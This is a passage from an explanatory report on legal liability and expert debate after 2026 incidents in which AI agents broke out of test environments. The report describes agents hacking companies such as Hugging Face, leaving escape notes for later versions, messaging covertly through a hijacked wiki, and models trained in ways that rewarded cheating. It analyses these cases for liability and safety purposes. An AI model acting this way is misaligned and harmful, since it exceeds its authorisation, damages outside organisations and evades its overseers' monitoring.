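|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| B | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | About 0 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

Juror A moved all 15 points to the deployer. Juror B kept everyone's relative share the same, reasoning that the people and the company should share the responsibility. Juror C took 10 points away from the deployer after learning that the AI could not be at fault. This is hard to explain as a way of reassigning the AI's share, so perhaps the juror reconsidered the case.

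### Why one measure gives 73% and the other 27%

Nguyen and colleagues counted a record as leakage if the victim's or user's share of fault exceeded the expected share by more than one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 records in which the AI had been blamed (73%). It leaked only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 records (27%). This excludes two records in which the AI had received all the fault, which made rescaling impossible.

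The gap between the two measures comes from jurors like Juror B, whom only the absolute measure counts. The measures differ most when a juror had given the deployer nothing. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 20%, the user 60% and the AI 20%, then scales the victim's and user's shares up to 25% and 75%. The absolute measure counts 20 points of leakage, while the proportional measure counts none.

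Each measure therefore depends on a view about who ought to answer for an AI. The absolute measure treats the AI as the deployer's employee or product, which is the point lawyers dispute. The proportional measure treats it like a bankrupt defendant. In a California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the court ignored the shares of insolvent parties and raised the other two defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. American law usually handles missing shares this way. But a bankrupt co-defendant may have no connection to the others, whereas the deployer built the AI and earns money from it, so the analogy favors the deployer.

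The 27% is better evidence that jurors shifted blame towards victims and users, since the 73% includes everyone who only rescaled, but it comes from just 26 records. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shifts may reflect jurors changing their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. About a quarter of the AI-blaming records also come from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, where the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm. Moving fault from the AI to the user or the victim in those cases seems like a correction.

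### What leakage costs the victim

Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault. A victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland and a few other states still use, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

How much the victim collects also depends on whether the user can pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the combined amount from either defendant. The table applies these rules to the three verdicts.

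| Rule | Juror A | Juror B | Juror C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, both defendants can pay | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| The same, but the user has no money and liability is proportionate | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| The same, but the user has no money and liability is joint and several | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The victim receives $15,000 less under Juror C's verdict than under Juror A's if everyone can pay, and $25,000 less if the user can't pay and liability is proportionate. Shifting blame from the company to the user can therefore hurt victims too, because an individual is usually poorer than an AI company.

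Under contributory negligence, the three jurors' findings lead to the same result, because each juror had already found the victim 10% at fault. But if a victim starts at 0% and a juror moves one percentage point of the AI's share to that victim, the victim loses the whole $100,000. Proportional rescaling would leave that victim's share at 0%.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly. This would protect victims when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, though not when it shifts to the victims themselves. But a deployer with 1% of the fault could have to pay nearly all the damages, which the researchers concede could burden small companies.

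Jurors who know about such a rule might also invent a little fault for a rich company. The third phase tested this. Among jurors who had learned such a rule, only 10 of 258 records crossed a threshold that changed who owed what, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not. A few of the crossings look deliberate. One juror raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, the minimum at which it would also have to cover the user's share, and justified this by citing a company assurance that the story never mentioned.

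### What mock jurors can't show

Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with a bachelor's degree and a nearly perfect record on Prolific. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 quit, and everyone who continued had to pass questions on arithmetic and legal reasoning. Real juries include people who would have failed those questions. Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with each other, and this might either correct an odd verdict like Juror C's or spread it to other jurors.

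A real verdict form would not list the AI, and some participants may have assigned it fault because the experiment gave them a box for it. Real jurors also never assign 15% of the fault to an AI and then have to take it back. The experiment can show that people are willing to fault an AI, but not how often that affects a real verdict or in which direction.

None of the four cases involves an AI that breaks out of its limits. The data-loss case comes closest, but GenAIZ had the password and the user had asked it to fix the site. The researchers also wrote the victims and users as careless to bring the verdicts close to the legal thresholds. Most of the 2026 incidents had no separate user, and no evidence suggests that the victims were as careless as a shop owner who ignores two reminders to back up. Jurors might still assign some fault to a victim with weak security, or to an outside tester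 such as Irregular, but no experiment has tested this.

Jurors could also blame the company more after a containment failure. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a consultant's forecast rather than a finding, but it is consistent with the bank experiment, in which participants blamed the developer more than the AI that had chosen to hack.

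### Negligence, the default in American courts

If an AI broke into a company's systems, the company would most likely sue the developer for negligence, according to the legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. It would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks that if American courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable, which would require no proof of carelessness.

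Negligence law rewards companies for being careful, and Calo says it has pushed firms towards better controls in computer security. A negligence claim also doesn't require a theory of AI minds. Anat Lior, another law professor, compares the problem to a driverless car running a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software. In the Hugging Face case, a claimant could point to monitors that were not running and warning signs that OpenAI missed.

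Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an AI agent. A developer could also argue that it could not have foreseen what its model did, though this gets harder with every incident that makes the news. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under negligence, the victim bears the loss when a careful developer's model still does harm, which is a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap.

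Hacking law has a worse gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on breaking into computers, requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when the intruder is a program rather than a person. An appeals court ruled in August on AI agents that entered Amazon customers' accounts, but those agents were acting for human users. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

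Whether software can intend something has legal consequences that may be counterintuitive. People who see an AI as a scheming agent would presumably want someone punished, but the more the AI devised the scheme itself, the harder it is to find a human who intended it. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it depends on the company's carelessness rather than anyone's intent.

No court has yet ruled on the Hugging Face break-in. The company's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune. However, Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in.

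### Treating the AI as an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In one Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

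Applying this rule to AI would give the same result Juror A reached and prevent leakage. It would also remove an odd incentive for companies to replace people with AI agents, which would save on liability as well as wages if companies were liable only for their human staff. The main objection is that the rule makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, and it isn't clear that software can commit one. Lawyers would have to ask whether an AI had been careless by the standard of a reasonable person or of a reasonable AI. Employers can also escape liability when employees act far outside their job, and a company could try to argue that its AI did so in a containment incident.

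A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result for a chatbot in February 2024, without calling it an employee. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot wrongly suggested that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after the flight. Moffatt claimed about $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled for Moffatt and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, according to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024).

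*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

These rulings make it difficult for a company to disown what its AI tells customers, but they decide little else. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it. Both cases also concern information a company published under its own name. If a model broke into a stranger's server, a court would need a different reason to hold the company liable, because the break-in would not be a statement made on the company's behalf.

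### Treating the AI as a product

Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In 1944 the California judge Roger Traynor argued for this rule in a case about a Coca-Cola bottle, because a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost across its customers. The same argument applies easily to large AI companies. No American state has adopted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

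The European Union is about to apply the rule to software. Its new product liability directive counts AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 onwards, one day earlier than its original wording said (European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Older products stay under the previous rules unless an update or other change is substantial enough to bring them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Developers update AI models constantly, so there will probably be disputes about what counts as substantial.

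According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, injured people still have to prove their case, but the directive makes this easier and lets them claim full compensation from any one of the companies liable for the same damage. A court would only have to decide whether the product was defective, not how autonomous the AI was. That could still be difficult, because a model may behave badly only once in a million uses.

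The directive would have been of little use in the 2026 incidents, regardless of the dates. It covers damage to natural persons, according to the European Parliament's summary, and the known victims of the break-ins were organisations. It also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, which probably excludes a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves other claims under national law in place, so a company such as Hugging Face would have to prove a breach of contract or fault. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but withdrew it.

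### California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (now *Civil Code section 1714.46*) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" they are being sued over.

The case for the law is that companies profit from an AI's autonomy and should not be able to use it as an excuse. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes the law's sponsor calling it a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point in September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson regards humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, and that he said nobody asks what to do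 about a tool when it does what someone told it to do. His point holds for tools that follow instructions, but the 2026 incidents caused alarm because the models did things nobody had told them to do.

The law doesn't make anyone liable, so a claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. A company that can't argue "the AI did it by itself" can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the AI did, an argument that relies on much the same facts.

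The law also doesn't prevent blame leakage. It limits what defendants can argue, but the juror who put 65% of the fault on GenAIZ had heard no argument from a defence lawyer. Defendants may still accuse the user or the victim of carelessness, so a company has an incentive to direct that blame towards them. But California uses comparative negligence, so a victim with a small share of the fault can still recover some damages.

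### Making the AI a legal person, or forbidding it

The most radical answer is to let people sue the AI itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters need not believe that machines are conscious, since the law already treats corporations as persons without assuming that they are conscious. An AI with its own assets or insurance could compensate victims even when no human had been careless, which would close the responsibility gap.

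American legislators have mostly moved the other way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that since 2022, bills in twelve states have sought to ban legal personhood for AI, declare AI non-conscious or do something related, and that those in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed. The bills are partly motivated by liability. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and told reporters that an AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Other sponsors had religious reasons.

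Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, accepts the concern about liability but objects to permanent bans. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), he points out that none of the bills expires or provides for a scientific review, and suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it. Bills that declare AI non-conscious also go further than they need to, because a legislature can make companies pay for what their AI does without deciding whether the AI feels anything. The bans do less for victims than their sponsors suggest, since they rule out the AI as a defendant without naming another. The Air Canada tribunal needed no such law to reject the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity.

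The practical case against personhood is still strong. A company could give its AI a small fund and let it take the blame, much as firms use thinly funded subsidiaries. Jurors in the experiment faulted the AI in a quarter of records, and personhood would make those shares legally binding. In the manuscript case, if liability were proportionate and the AI had no money, the author would collect $75,000 under the starting division instead of the $90,000 that Juror A's verdict allows. That is the same loss as under Juror C's verdict when both defendants can pay, and it would happen without any juror changing their mind.

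## What experts said about the incidents and why they disagreed

Between July and November, experts who commented on the 2026 incidents disagreed about what had happened, what to call it and what it meant for more capable models. A court can make a company pay for a break-in without deciding whether its AI wanted anything, but the experts had no such rule to follow. Their statements allow a rough check of whether people who see these systems as agents judge the companies differently from people who see them as tools.

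### An open door

Many computer security specialists saw a familiar kind of mistake. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that OpenAI's agent had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, and he said the agent had basically cheated. He was struck by how the agent combined several weaknesses and kept going into a live system, and he thought OpenAI had been "probably slightly reckless" to let it get that far.

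Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought the test itself was normal but that OpenAI should probably have cut it off from every outside network. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had only now begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. Ross McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, on the blog of the security firm Sophos, that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and that security fundamentals from three decades ago still decide how such cases end.

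The trade publication CSO Online interviewed about half a dozen security professionals in October, and they were blunter. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog written by an AI, reports their comments second-hand, so the gist is more reliable than the exact words. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a security hole caused by bad configuration, not on clever agents. Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND complained that the break-in went on for days before anyone noticed. The post contrasts this with the French developer Mistral, which caught its own model trying to work outside a test environment and cut it off.

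Some security firms had seen agents do this before. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an agent at the start-up Armadin that tried to break out of the machine hosting its exercise because it reasoned that escaping might get it to the flag. Armadin co-founder Evan Peña said the firm had to learn to give agents rules of engagement and to stop them looking for flags all the time. Another practitioner, Antani, accused the big labs of "fear-mongering" and said it made the whole profession roll its eyes.

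This history supports the security specialists' case less than they seem to think. If agents had left their exercises before, it is fair to criticize the labs for not being ready. But if agents at unrelated companies keep doing it, the behavior probably comes partly from how the agents work or how their developers trained them, and not only from one company's firewall.

The results of the UK AI Security Institute's tests are also harder to blame on open access, because the institute had allowed that access on purpose. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, argues that the problem there was an agent that could do more than anyone had authorised. A better sandbox would not have fixed this, though clearer rules or live monitoring might have.

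### What "rogue" means

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to call OpenAI's agent rogue. In Scientific American, Hobbhahn explained that the word fits if it means behaving far outside what OpenAI intended rather than developing malicious goals. Hobbhahn said that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve the task, but still held OpenAI responsible: "You have to be able to contain it."

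Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree less than their wording suggests. Neither thinks the agent was malicious, and both criticise OpenAI. But Woodward takes OpenAI's request to be only the stated goal, while Hobbhahn also includes the limits that nobody should need to spell out. Suppose a manager asks an employee to find out a rival's prices, and the employee burgles the rival's office. The employee did what the manager asked in Woodward's sense but not in Hobbhahn's, though both could agree on every detail of the burglary.

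Several people who reject the word "rogue" also explain the models' behaviour in terms of goals. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* cites the computer scientist Salvatore Stolfo's view that the models pursued the goals people had assigned them, so none of them "went rogue". It then suggests that OpenAI's model recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle, which attributes quite a lot of agency to the model. Nathaniel Jones of the security firm Darktrace, in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, similarly described the break-in as an effective solution "from the models' perspective", and concluded that a legitimate goal does not guarantee legitimate behaviour.

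Fewer commentators refuse to talk about goals at all, though Jane McCallion, managing editor of ITPro, came close. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* includes the heading "There's no agency in the agent", and McCallion wrote that AI can only act within the parameters people have set. Reuters had reported that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. McCallion suggested that the software may simply have been updating a file as part of its task.

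OpenAI's later account of agents messaging each other makes this unlikely. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated the incident without payment from OpenAI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as reporting that about 1,200 separate agents communicated illicitly and 700 of them worked together on the attack. The main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files posted in less than a week.

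None of this proves that the agents have a will. But McCallion's approach did badly by Dennett's standard, which is whether treating a system as an agent helps to predict its behavior. Someone who had asked what the agents were trying to achieve, and whether sharing notes would help them achieve it, would have better predicted what they did.

### A warning, or good publicity

Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saw the incident mainly as a lesson about the next models. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted him calling it "a warning shot to not make them smarter". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio called the incident a "wake-up call" and expected more autonomous cyberattacks if AI development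 continues on its current path.

This warning assumes that models will improve faster than the means of containing them. A person can accept it without thinking that OpenAI's models were malicious, or even that OpenAI was unusually careless. One break-in offers only limited support for the assumption, because OpenAI's monitors, one of its means of containment, were off.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell who studies how to control the behaviour of AI models, was calmer. He told Ortutay and colleagues that the skills that let a model attack systems also help people to defend them. He also saw a commercial motive in OpenAI's announcement. The company was working towards a stock market listing, and its investors take stories about how dangerous its models are as a sign of how powerful they are.

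The mathematician Ann Dooms took the criticism of OpenAI further in an essay for VUB, a university in Brussels. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the OpenAI agents as three successive "AI civilisations", with secret messages and self-sacrifice. Dooms objected that such language keeps people from scrutinising serious technical blunders and even leads them to admire OpenAI. She accused the company of encouraging this language.

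Dooms explains the behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the formula can't detect a forbidden action that leads to a good result, training will reward that action. On this account, the agents had no bad intentions, and the people who built their "inadequate scoring and action-detection system" are to blame.

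This is a plausible account of how the agents came to behave as they did, but it doesn't replace an explanation in terms of their goals. Evolution explains why foxes hunt, but a farmer who wants to predict where a fox will go tonight still needs to know that it wants chickens. The claim that humanlike language protects OpenAI is doubtful, because in the experiments on blame, giving an AI more autonomy or personality did not reliably reduce the blame on its developer when participants could rate each party separately. Dooms may still be right that a story about civilisations draws attention away from the monitoring.

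### The companies' own accounts

OpenAI first described the Hugging Face case as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which emphasises how able the models were. According to Hermes, OpenAI later reclassified the incident as "misaligned behaviour", a less flattering description, while Google declined to call its own case misalignment.

Anthropic changed its account the most. In July it treated its incidents mainly as an operational failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment focused on those faults but still named a configuration error as the immediate cause.

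As Anthropic attributed more of the behaviour to its models, it also accepted more blame for how it had trained them. In September, it disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had practised on tasks designed to teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now calls leaving out those tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

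The table compares the main positions. A dash means that the person's quoted remarks do not address the question.

| Source | Did the system do what it was asked? | Do goals explain its behaviour? | Who failed? | What follows for stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward | Yes, by cheating | Yes, it kept pursuing its objective | OpenAI, for letting it get so far | – |
| Saxe | – | – | OpenAI, for poor isolation | Failed tests can now do real damage |
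| Hobbhahn | No, hacking a company was off limits | Yes, but not malicious ones | OpenAI, for not containing it | – |
| Soares | – | – | – | Developers should not make them smarter |
| Dooms | It did what raised its score | No, bad scoring does | OpenAI, for technical blunders | The worst accident is still to come |
| OpenAI | It went far beyond the test | Yes, passing the test | The models and OpenAI's monitoring | Monitor whole sequences of actions |
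| Anthropic, September | It pursued the task by harmful means | Yes, solving the exercise | The test set-up and Anthropic's training | Nobody yet knows how to align extremely powerful ones |

Seven of the 20 cells for the outside experts are blank. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Saxe and Woodward both fault OpenAI's containment, but Saxe also called the incident "an inflection point in AI safety", a remark similar to those of Soares.

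### Does seeing an agent explain the split?

If the experts disagreed because they differed in how much agency they attributed to the AI, those who explain its behaviour by its goals should blame the companies less than the other experts do, and worry more about stronger models.

Commentators attributed the same events to different causes. The experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. Dooms traced the behaviour to the scoring, and Anthropic eventually traced part of it to the way its models reasoned. In the path model of blame, the cause an observer identifies determines whom they consider next, so disagreement about the cause could lead to different verdicts.

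These experts mostly agreed on whom to blame, whether or not they attributed agency to the AI. Everyone in the table who addressed who failed named the company, at least in part. Hobbhahn accepts the word "rogue" and says that OpenAI had to contain its model. Dooms rejects that kind of language and also blames OpenAI.

The prediction that experts who regard AI as mere software will be less alarmed also has little support. In Techdirt, Glyn Moody called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait, but the same article's headline was about increasingly concerned researchers calling for a slowdown. Moody was also worried that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and had impersonated its administrator. Dooms doesn't believe in sentient machines but expects worse accidents.

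Agency attribution could still matter, but quotations chosen by journalists cannot show what caused anyone's view. A reporter keeps two or three sentences of an interview, often because they contrast with what someone else said, and leaves out the rest of the speaker's reasoning. Even if everyone who said "rogue" also wanted a pause in AI development, they might have chosen the word because they wanted the pause. A better study would ask a larger group of experts all four questions and randomly vary which evidence about the incident they read first.

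### Profession, forecasts, money and missing facts

The experts' professions predict their statements better than the word "rogue" does. Experts tended to ask about the part of the problem they know how to fix. Those who secure computer networks tended to ask which control had failed, while those who work on AI alignment tended to ask what the model was trying to do or what the next one might do. But Saxe and Jones, who work in security, took the models' behaviour seriously, and Thickstun, who studies the control of AI models, did not sound alarmed. The computer security expert featured in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) also went beyond technical fixes and argued for regulation.

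Soares and Thickstun disagreed most, probably because they expect different things of future models. Their quoted remarks don't conflict on what OpenAI's models did or whether the models have minds. Soares has expected since before July that much smarter systems would be disastrous. For someone who expects models to stay about as capable as they are now, better isolation and monitoring would largely solve the problem.

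Someone who expects rapid progress will notice that OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw. A security team can't check for such a flaw in advance, though complete physical separation from outside networks would probably have contained them. Attributing agency to AI may matter here too, because predicting that stronger models will resist containment partly means predicting what they will try to do.

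Some commentators saw a commercial motive in Anthropic's disclosure. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, dismissed it in TechRadar as an unimpressive marketing move after the attention OpenAI had received. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Several of the quoted critics work for security firms, which also stand to gain from the view that labs need better security.

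Financial motives may well affect what people emphasise, but they don't explain much, because an AI company can profit from either a frightening account, which makes its model look powerful, or a reassuring one, which makes it look safe to buy. Anthropic's July account played down the models' part in the incidents, which would be odd if the company were trying to boast about their power. Its September admission that it had released the more usable and less aligned version of Mythos 5 is even harder to explain as marketing, and it deserves more trust than a self-serving claim because it went against the company's interests.

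Missing information contributed most to the disagreement in July. Saxe, Woodward and Hobbhahn all spoke before the longer investigations came out. Saxe acknowledged not knowing the details of OpenAI's set-up and wanted the company to publish more. Cotra, who helped run METR's investigation, had expected that a few agents had escaped and left each other notes, and was surprised by the scale of what METR found.

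More facts changed some minds, including Anthropic's. But in October, after METR and Anthropic had published detailed findings, the practitioners in CSO Online's article gave much the same verdict as others had in July. Even Anthropic's researchers, who had the transcripts and could rerun the models, sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning.

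That disagreement is perhaps the best sign that attributing mental states matters in its own right, since these people shared an employer and most of the evidence. But they disagreed about what the models believed, and Anthropic's account does not link this to any disagreement about who was to blame.

### The same open door with different models

The purely technical view is most persuasive in the Anthropic cases, because the models there were not isolated and had not been told which systems were off limits. A critic could reasonably question whether the model's character explains anything further.

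The best reply is that different models behaved differently after the same human error. The incidents alone can't establish this, since each model had a different exercise, and Anthropic warned in July that they were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". For its September assessment, Anthropic ran something closer to a controlled comparison. Researchers took three of the transcripts, cut each off just before a harmful step, and had nine models continue from there for one turn. The table shows roughly how often three of the nine models did not take the harmful step.

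| Point in the transcript | The model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing a malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| The research model turns to systems near its target | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Every model had the same opportunity, so opportunity can't explain why Opus 5 always held back where Mythos 5 usually went ahead. The table also shows that a model's caution can vary by case, since Opus 5 held back every time in one case and almost never in another.

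The models also responded to different kinds of evidence. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate at which the model acted against it stayed at about two-thirds. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing or attacking anything. A direct note from the operator brought the rate to zero. An observer could have predicted these results by treating Opus 4.7 as an agent that believed it had permission, but not from the explanation that the internet was open.

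Training also made a large difference. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. Attacks occurred in 38% of runs with a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating.

The finding that conduct varied by model is fairly safe, because the differences are large and not all of them favor the newer models, but the exact percentages are much less reliable. In the replays, a model had to continue a history that another model had written, which may not show how it would act from the start. Other AI models graded most of the outputs. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that its newer models behave better, and METR's independent review had only begun when Anthropic published the assessment.

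Defenders of the technical view can reasonably answer that the models' differences would have harmed nobody outside Anthropic if the connection had been closed, as the company itself accepts. People also produced those differences, since employees decided which version of Mythos 5 to release, and the tendency to cheat in the simulation came from training tasks that people had built badly. If "the model was reckless" means "the company trained it to be reckless", then Dooms and the security specialists can accept every number in the assessment and still say that the company failed both by leaving the connection open and in how it trained the model.

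They can also point to the missing instructions. When researchers reminded Mythos 5, just before its next action, which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with never without the reminder. Stating the scope in the original prompt might have prevented much of what happened.

The reminder's effect might also have worn off. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time, and the incident ran to nearly 1,900 actions. The technical view is therefore convincing about who was responsible but less so about what needs fixing. Closing the connection fixes the test environment, but a company's customers will give the same model internet access on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did, and what happens then depends much more on the model.

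## Surveys of public opinion about AI minds and AI risk

Journalists chose which experts to quote about the incidents, whereas pollsters put the same question to hundreds or thousands of people.

Poll results depend heavily on how the pollster finds respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for example by dialling random phone numbers. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of American respondents under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

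### How many people think AI can feel

The longest-running survey on AI minds is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run in the United States since 2021. It recruits from commercial panels and matches its sample to the census. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in November and December 2024, 17% of the survey's 1,099 respondents believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% did not, and 38% were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI is possible at all, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. These figures are a baseline from well before the incidents.

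Some of the 17% who answered "yes" to the first question may have been thinking of agency as well as feelings, because laypeople in the pilot studies for the Corion experiments also associated sentience with free will and humanlike intelligence.

In the same survey, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. The AIMS figures for agreement exclude people with no opinion, which makes support look somewhat higher than it is. Still, far more people want to ban sentient AI than think it exists, so most supporters of a ban can't be reacting to a belief that AI is already sentient.

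*Public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports that Americans in the AIMS survey saw more of a mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021, and also expected more harm from it. In 2023, the median guess was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

Newer polls provide less evidence about how people perceive AI minds. In an Economist/YouGov poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 43% of Americans rated AI's thinking and reasoning as worse than a human's and 21% as about the same (YouGov, 2026). Thinking is part of perceived agency, but the question leaves out goals and self-control, which matter more when a model breaks into a company. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* addresses autonomy more directly. It reports that people are far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use themselves, although 72% have now used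 at least one major AI tool.

The 2024 AIMS survey is also relevant to the experiments about wording and blame, several of which recruited through Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Their answers differed significantly from the main sample's on 82% of the items. Only 11% of the Prolific respondents thought sentient AI already exists, their average mind perception score was about a tenth lower than the main sample's, and they saw less risk in AI. They were also more educated and more liberal, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample, but such differences didn't reliably explain the gap in attitudes.

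Random assignment still makes comparisons within those experiments fair, but the percentages are less reliable as estimates for the general population. If 36% of mock jurors from Prolific put some fault on an AI, the share among the public could well be different, and adjusting for age or education would not be enough to correct the difference.

### What people said after July

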